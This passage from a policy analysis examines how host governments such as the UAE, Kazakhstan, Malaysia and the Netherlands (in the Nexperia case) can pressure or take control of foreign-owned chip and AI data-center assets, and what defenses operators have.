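Analysts disagree about whether these deals will make the United States dependent on the Gulf or the reverse. Just Security argues that Washington has given away control over computing power and got little in return. Its evidence is mostly the July rule, under which American officials lost the conditions they had attached to earlier licenses. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. Just Security expects the UAE to gain influence over American AI policy as more of the industry's infrastructure moves there, which is the structural leverage Brookings warned about.

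Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* puts more weight on the supply of chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia want to become major AI powers, but only the United States can currently provide the best chips in large numbers, because export controls on chipmaking tools hold back Chinese manufacturers. The article recommends that Washington make continued access to chips conditional on concessions. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise treats advanced chips, particularly their design, as the one ingredient of AI that the United States monopolizes. This supports both views, since it implies that other countries can supply the data centers and the power.

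Lawfare's argument concerns chips that the Gulf has yet to receive, while Just Security's concerns what happens to them after they arrive. Washington has considerable leverage over new chips, as G42's April deadline shows, but can use it only if it is willing to withhold them. Just Security presents evidence that the administration often prefers to please an ally. The host has the stronger position on chips already in Abu Dhabi, for the few years they remain useful.

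Just Security warned that lifting the license requirement also lifted the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers in the UAE. That worry has become less pressing since August, because the American rule of November 2026, which also caused trouble in Malaysia, restored a license requirement for much of that use. Washington regained some of the control it had given up without reversing the July rule, so its concessions are easier to undo than Just Security suggested.

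The Gulf's leverage also depends on how much computing power it hosts. OpenAI and its partners originally planned 10,000 MW of Stargate sites in the United States. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi would equal 2 percent of that, and OpenAI could probably do without them. The full 5,000 MW planned there would equal half, and if American companies used most of it, they could not replace it quickly. The United States has more leverage for now, because almost nothing is in service and an approval is due to expire in April.

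## What the cases show about who ends up in control

The eight cases come from different countries and industries. They are not a random sample, and the Gulf case includes no known threat by a host government. Comparing them still helps separate measures that changed who controlled a facility from those that mainly changed how much money it made. In the table, "easy to deny" means that officials could plausibly give an ordinary reason for the measure, whether or not that reason was true.

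| Case | Lever | Speed | Cost to the host | Denying intent | Reversal | Decisions that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Power price, deposit, approvals | Months | Low, with many applicants waiting | Easy, because the grid is short of capacity | Easy so far | Whether new sites run; income, if a surcharge comes |
| Kazakhstan | Power cut-off, then taxes and quotas | Minutes for the cut-off | Low, perhaps $13 million a year in lost surcharge | Easy during a shortage | Easy in theory, but most mines never recovered | Whether machines ran; later also users and income |
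| Malaysia | Notice to landlords, chip permits | Days | Some Chinese business | Easy, by pointing to the American rule | Hard while the US blacklist stands | Who uses the machines |
| Georgia | Immigration raid | One day | A delayed factory and an angry ally | Easy, as law enforcement | Workers home in eight days, but staff still short a year later | When the plant could start |
| China | Licenses and local operators | Years | Some foreign technology and investment | Easy, because the rules are general | Hard once contracts and machines have changed hands | Users and access |
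| India | Retroactive tax, frozen shares | Months to freeze, years to settle | A $1.05 billion refund and a poor reputation | Hard, because the law overrode a court ruling | Nine years | Income |
| Content rules | Blocks, fines, threats to staff | Days | Low | Easy for child safety, hard for a voting guide | Easy to lift a block | What apps and models may show |
| The Gulf | Power, land, chips, capital | Minutes to months | High, because state companies own so much | Easy in private talks | Depends on the lever | None known |

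The fastest measures tended to give governments the least control. Kazakhstan's grid company could stop a mine from a control room, but officials could not then use the machines. China's licensing rules needed years to take full effect, but they put Chinese companies in charge of the customers, the server halls and requests from the police. To choose the users or read the data, a government needs someone inside who knows the system and has the passwords. Malaysia is a partial exception. It told landlords within hours to stop serving seven companies, but it could not choose their replacements.

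### When a price changes more than income

The type of pressure is only a rough guide to what changes. Prices and taxes can affect more than who gets the income, and power cuts, permits, staffing and local operators don't always change who uses the machines or who has access to them. Thailand's planned surcharge and India's old tax demands were mostly about money. But Kazakhstan's graduated tax removed the miners' main reason for being there and helped to stop machines that could have kept running, and the conditions of India's new tax holiday influence who runs the site. The loss of staff in Georgia delayed a factory without giving the US government any say in how the owners ran it.

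The size of a measure and the conditions attached to it explain more about the outcome than its type does. A charge of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour can close a bitcoin mine but barely affect an AI site. Operators have a reason to change how they use the machines if serving local customers qualifies them for an exemption, electricity or visas.

Delay can be as strong a threat as a large tax change. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing typical state tax incentives would cost their 100 MW American site $338 million over its life, while opening six months late would cost it $353 million. An office that can hold up a permit for six months can therefore, without winning a vote, threaten about as much financial harm as a legislature that can cancel those tax breaks.

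### How a late permit and a slow visa can lead to a local partner

Governments rarely use only one kind of pressure at a time. Suppose a foreign company has almost finished a 100 MW data center. The city is three months late with the permit to occupy the building, and the immigration office is taking three months to issue visas to the engineers who will test the equipment. A local businessman then offers $250 million for 5 percent of the site and says he can help with the paperwork. At the Carnegie study's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, the stake is worth about $500 million, so accepting the offer would cost the company about $250 million.

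Neither delay alone would be worth $250 million to avoid. If the two overlap, the site opens three months late, which the study estimates would cost $178 million, so the company should refuse the offer. But if the immigration office won't start on the visas until the building has its permit, the delays add up to six months and $353 million. In that case, if the businessman really can end both, the company should accept when it thinks the chance of the full delay is above 71 percent ($250 million ÷ $353 million).

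Lenders can add to the pressure. As Quinn Emanuel points out, loan agreements turn a project's assumptions about permits and power into conditions the borrower must meet. If a delay of more than four months triggered $50 million in penalties, the threshold would fall to 62 percent.

The businessman may also ask to appoint the site manager. A company in a hurry might consider this minor, but the manager decides who enters the server halls. If the company agreed, a six-month delay would have permanently changed physical access, although no official had asked for anything. If the businessman was secretly acting for an official, the company might also have broken its home country's bribery laws.

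The company needs to avoid only one of the two delays. If it applies for the visas a year ahead, or trains local engineers to do the tests, the late permit can cost it at most $178 million, and it can turn the partner down.

### When ownership becomes a claim for compensation

Title to a data center is worth something as long as the owner can decide how to use the machines, remove or sell them, or collect the income. It means little once other people decide whether the machines run, who uses them and who has access, and the government can block their sale or export. The owner may still receive income, but it is then like a lender with an unreliable borrower. If the income stops too, the owner is left mostly with a claim for compensation.

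Control does not always require legal ownership. Amazon sold its Beijing servers but still influences the service because the Chinese operator needs Amazon's software.

The case of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how much control a government can take over a company without taking ownership. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household electronics, and the Chinese company Wingtech owns it through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for securing supplies in an emergency. This let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future in Europe or the European supply chain, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). *Government intervention*, a note by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes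 the order as a ban of up to a year on changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, operations or staff.

Karremans said he acted because the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. In a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he rejected reports that the state had taken control of Nexperia and said it was acting as a supervisor. He was right that the order did not let officials run the factories, but an owner that cannot change a company's assets, technology, operations or staff can do little except let it carry on as before.

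Wingtech lost more through the courts. On October 1 some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes within companies, to investigate. The court suspended Zhang the next day, according to a timeline from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. It soon transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The case was legally separate from the government's order, and the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls it completely separate, but the state joined the case to explain its order to the judges. Court documents record that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to be exempt from US export restrictions.

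China retaliated on October 4 by requiring licenses for shipments from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Some customers ran short of chips and stopped production. The United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports on November 1. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days, but Nexperia still had to tell him about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites. He could not give Wingtech its votes back, because that decision was up to the court.

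In February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation at Nexperia and kept its measures in place. Yuching still owns the shares and has temporarily lost only its voting majority, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal* reports that an advocate-general has advised the Dutch Supreme Court to let five of the chamber's rulings stand. The minister's order could last a year at most, so it should have expired in September 2026.

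Nexperia has lost control of five subsidiaries in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company's one-off losses for 2025 came to more than half its yearly revenue of $2.04 billion. The court-appointed officials who now oversee Nexperia blame Wingtech and the local managers, and say Wingtech controls the Chinese units. Those units used to depend on silicon wafers from Nexperia's European factories but have been finding other suppliers. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

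In July 2026 the two governments agreed to help the companies settle their dispute by consultation, according to Xinhua's *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (2026). But the dispute got worse. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, as well as Nexperia's stakes in Chinese subsidiaries. In November Nexperia sued its parent for damages it put at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

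On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and confirmed that the officials could look for investors. Wingtech says the fines could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It also says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and a minority share of the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership and are not currently trying to divide the company. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China.

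Yuching owns Nexperia but cannot choose its management, and Nexperia no longer controls the Chinese factories it owns. Control has gone to whoever has the support of the courts and officials where the factories are. Ownership still matters because it will help determine who gets paid if the officials sell shares or the parties settle.

A similar order over a foreign data center could stop the operator from shipping its chips abroad or replacing its local managers. The home state could retaliate by withholding new chips, spare parts or software updates. The host could then end up with authority over the building, electricity and staff, but with aging machines that nobody could replace.

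### Telling pressure from ordinary regulation

Four questions help to identify pressure:

- **Timing.** Did the measure follow a refusal or a dispute with the company?
- **Targeting.** Does it apply to one company, or to everyone who causes the same problem?
- **Unrelated demand.** Do officials want something that the measure's stated purpose does not explain?
- **Relief on compliance.** Does the burden end when the company grants that demand?

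The strongest evidence that a government is using a rule to pressure a data center's owner is a demand unrelated to that rule. Without such a demand, lifting a restriction after the owner complies proves little, because ordinary rules work that way too. For example, a building inspector lets a site open once the owner has fixed the wiring.

Ireland's rules for connecting data centers to the grid are a good test case. Data centers used about 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. The December 2025 policy requires a new site to have backup power that can also supply the electricity market, and eventually to cover 80 percent of its electricity use with renewable sources. For a 100 MW site running at full load, that is about 700 GWh of renewable electricity a year, roughly the output of 230 MW of onshore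 wind turbines.

The timing suggests that the rules respond to a grid problem, since the regulator had restricted connections around Dublin four years earlier. Most of the large operators are American, but the rules apply to new data centers whoever owns them. An operator could fairly complain that a factory drawing the same power faces different terms, though the regulator can answer that data centers caused most of the growth in power demand. The rules are expensive to meet, but they are regulation, because both main conditions concern the power system or its emissions and an operator that meets them does not have to grant any further favor.

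| Measure | Timing | Targeting | Unrelated demand | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish connection rules | After years of strain on the grid | New data centers | No | Connection on published terms |
| Russian threats over the Smart Voting app | Just before an election | Staff of two companies | Yes, removal of a voting guide | No reported arrests after the removal |
| Dutch order over Nexperia | After signs that assets were leaving | One company | None in the order itself | Suspension after the transfers stopped and exports resumed |
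| Chinese export limits on Nexperia | Four days after the Dutch order | One company | Probably, an end to the Dutch intervention | Began before the Dutch suspension |

China's measure looks like pressure on the Dutch government, which saw no clear security reason for it. But China eased the measure after an agreement with the United States, before the Netherlands had given way, so the evidence from the easing is mixed. The Dutch order shows that a measure can single out one company without being coercive if that company alone is causing the problem.

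The test is separate from whether a measure is legal. The warning signs that Quinn Emanuel lists for treaty claims include measures that are retroactive, discriminatory or disproportionate, or that break a specific promise. India's tax on Cairn breached a treaty, although India seems to have wanted only the money. Conversely, a government might break no treaty when it offers a permit in return for a favor.

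In practice an operator often knows only that its papers are late. Suppose that it starts with a 5 percent suspicion of pressure, that officials under orders to delay a permit do so 90 percent of the time, and that 10 percent of permits are late for ordinary reasons. By Bayes' rule, one late permit raises the probability of pressure to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32 percent.

If a visa is also late, and the same rates apply, the probability rises to 81 percent. But this holds only if ordinary delays at the two offices are independent. If the same budget cut has slowed both offices, the late visa adds almost no evidence, and the probability stays near 32 percent. An operator should find out how long other companies are waiting before it accuses anyone.

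### Does a host's power really grow after the investment?

Both Quinn Emanuel and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a host can bargain harder once a company has sunk its money, but neither offers data to support this. Research on other industries gives the assumption mixed support.

The best evidence that private operators can gain leverage over governments comes from infrastructure. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), the World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch studied more than 1,000 contracts that Latin American governments had awarded to private operators. The parties renegotiated about 30 percent of them, on average 2.2 years after the award. The operator asked for the new terms in 61 percent of those cases and the government in 26 percent. Once a city depends on a private water company, the government has trouble walking away, just as the company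 does. A data center that runs a country's hospitals and tax office would be in a similarly strong position.

*The Obsolescing Bargain Redux?* (Woodhouse 2006) examined 34 private power projects in 13 developing countries. Governments often reopened the contracts, especially after a currency crisis made the electricity unaffordable, but many projects survived on acceptable terms. Woodhouse partly credits investors who kept adjusting their deals instead of relying only on the contract. Rich countries also change terms after investors have built their projects. Spain cut the payments it had promised to solar and other renewable plants, and foreign investors filed about 50 treaty claims.

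Manufacturing fits the theory less well. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) used the share of a subsidiary that an American parent still owned to measure who had won the bargaining. It found that bargaining power affected the outcome, but it did not find the built-in decline in the parent's power over time that is typical of mines and oil fields. Ownership share is an imperfect measure of control, because a parent can keep every share and still lose control over how the factory operates.

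Outright seizures have become much rarer since the mid-1970s. Kobrin suggested in *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs* (1984) that governments had become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies and so had less need to take them over. If he was right, expropriations fell partly because governments turned to the kinds of measures in the eight cases.

Surveys also suggest that regulation causes trouble more often than seizure. The World Bank surveyed 754 executives of multinational companies with investments in developing countries for its *Global Investment Competitiveness Report 2017/2018*. Roughly half had experienced sudden harmful changes in the law or delays in getting permits, while only a few percent reported expropriation. The survey measured how common these incidents were, not how much money was lost, and most of the delays were probably ordinary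 bureaucracy.

Insurance records are a poor check on the survey. Political risk policies usually exclude losses from general rules that a government adopts in good faith, so most regulatory losses never become claims. The World Bank Group's insurer, MIGA, has paid very few claims since 1988, partly because it intervenes with governments before a dispute becomes a claim.

All these studies are biased toward investments that looked safe, because a company that expects bad treatment may never build. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that hosts do reopen deals, most often where the asset cannot be moved and the public pays for its output, but that time alone does not determine who wins.

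### What an operator gives up to protect itself

Operators can generate their own power, negotiate contracts that protect their tax terms, and take a host government to arbitration. They also have four other defenses, which involve changing how they build and use the site.

An operator can design its software so that another site can take over its workloads. Moving the data is fairly quick. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might take up 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit in about 19 minutes. Having enough free chips at the other site is harder. A company with five 100 MW sites that wants to survive the loss of any one must keep a fifth of its capacity in reserve. If each site's chips cost $2 billion and last four years, that reserve costs $500 million a year.

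The company can recover some of the cost of its spare chips by using them for low-priority research that it can interrupt. But it has to spread its machines over several countries, which makes the largest training runs slower or impossible. Laws that keep data in the host country may also forbid moving the work abroad. If many companies had to move at once, they would compete for the same spare chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could do real harm by taking it offline.

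A company that builds a site in phases can make each new phase depend on how well the government has treated it. Suppose a government could gain $100 million by pressuring the company over the finished part of the site, and each future phase is worth $60 million to the government. With two phases left, it would lose $120 million by breaking its word, so it should keep it. With one left, it would lose only $60 million, so the prospect of further investment no longer protects the company. Replacing the chips every few years helps because it leaves no obvious last phase.

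Opening half of a 100 MW site a year late costs roughly $270 million, based on the Carnegie figures. A later phase may also face stricter rules, as in Thailand.

A local partner, such as a pension fund or bank that owns part of the site, gives the government a reason to treat the site well, because a shutdown would hurt people at home. If the partner pays a fair price, the foreign company gives up future profit but gets money for it now. However, the partner's interests may be closer to the government's than to the company's. Relying on local managers is also risky, as Wingtech found when Nexperia's directors took their own company's chief executive to court. If the partner owns shares but can't log in to the site's systems, the company gets most of the political protection with less risk to the data.

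A company can keep the weights of its best models at home, as OpenAI could with its unreleased models, but the foreign site is then less useful for research. The host may also object that it is getting second-rate technology.

Splitting a model between two countries is rarely a practical way to keep control of it, because a chatbot produces its answer one token at a time. If each token needed a round trip of a tenth of a second to another country, a 500-token answer would take an extra 50 seconds. Some newer chips can keep weights encrypted in memory, but people with physical access may be able to get around this. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000 attached to a server's memory. With it they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and undermined the checks that Nvidia's version of this protection relies on. A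 local operator's staff would have the time and access to try the same attack.
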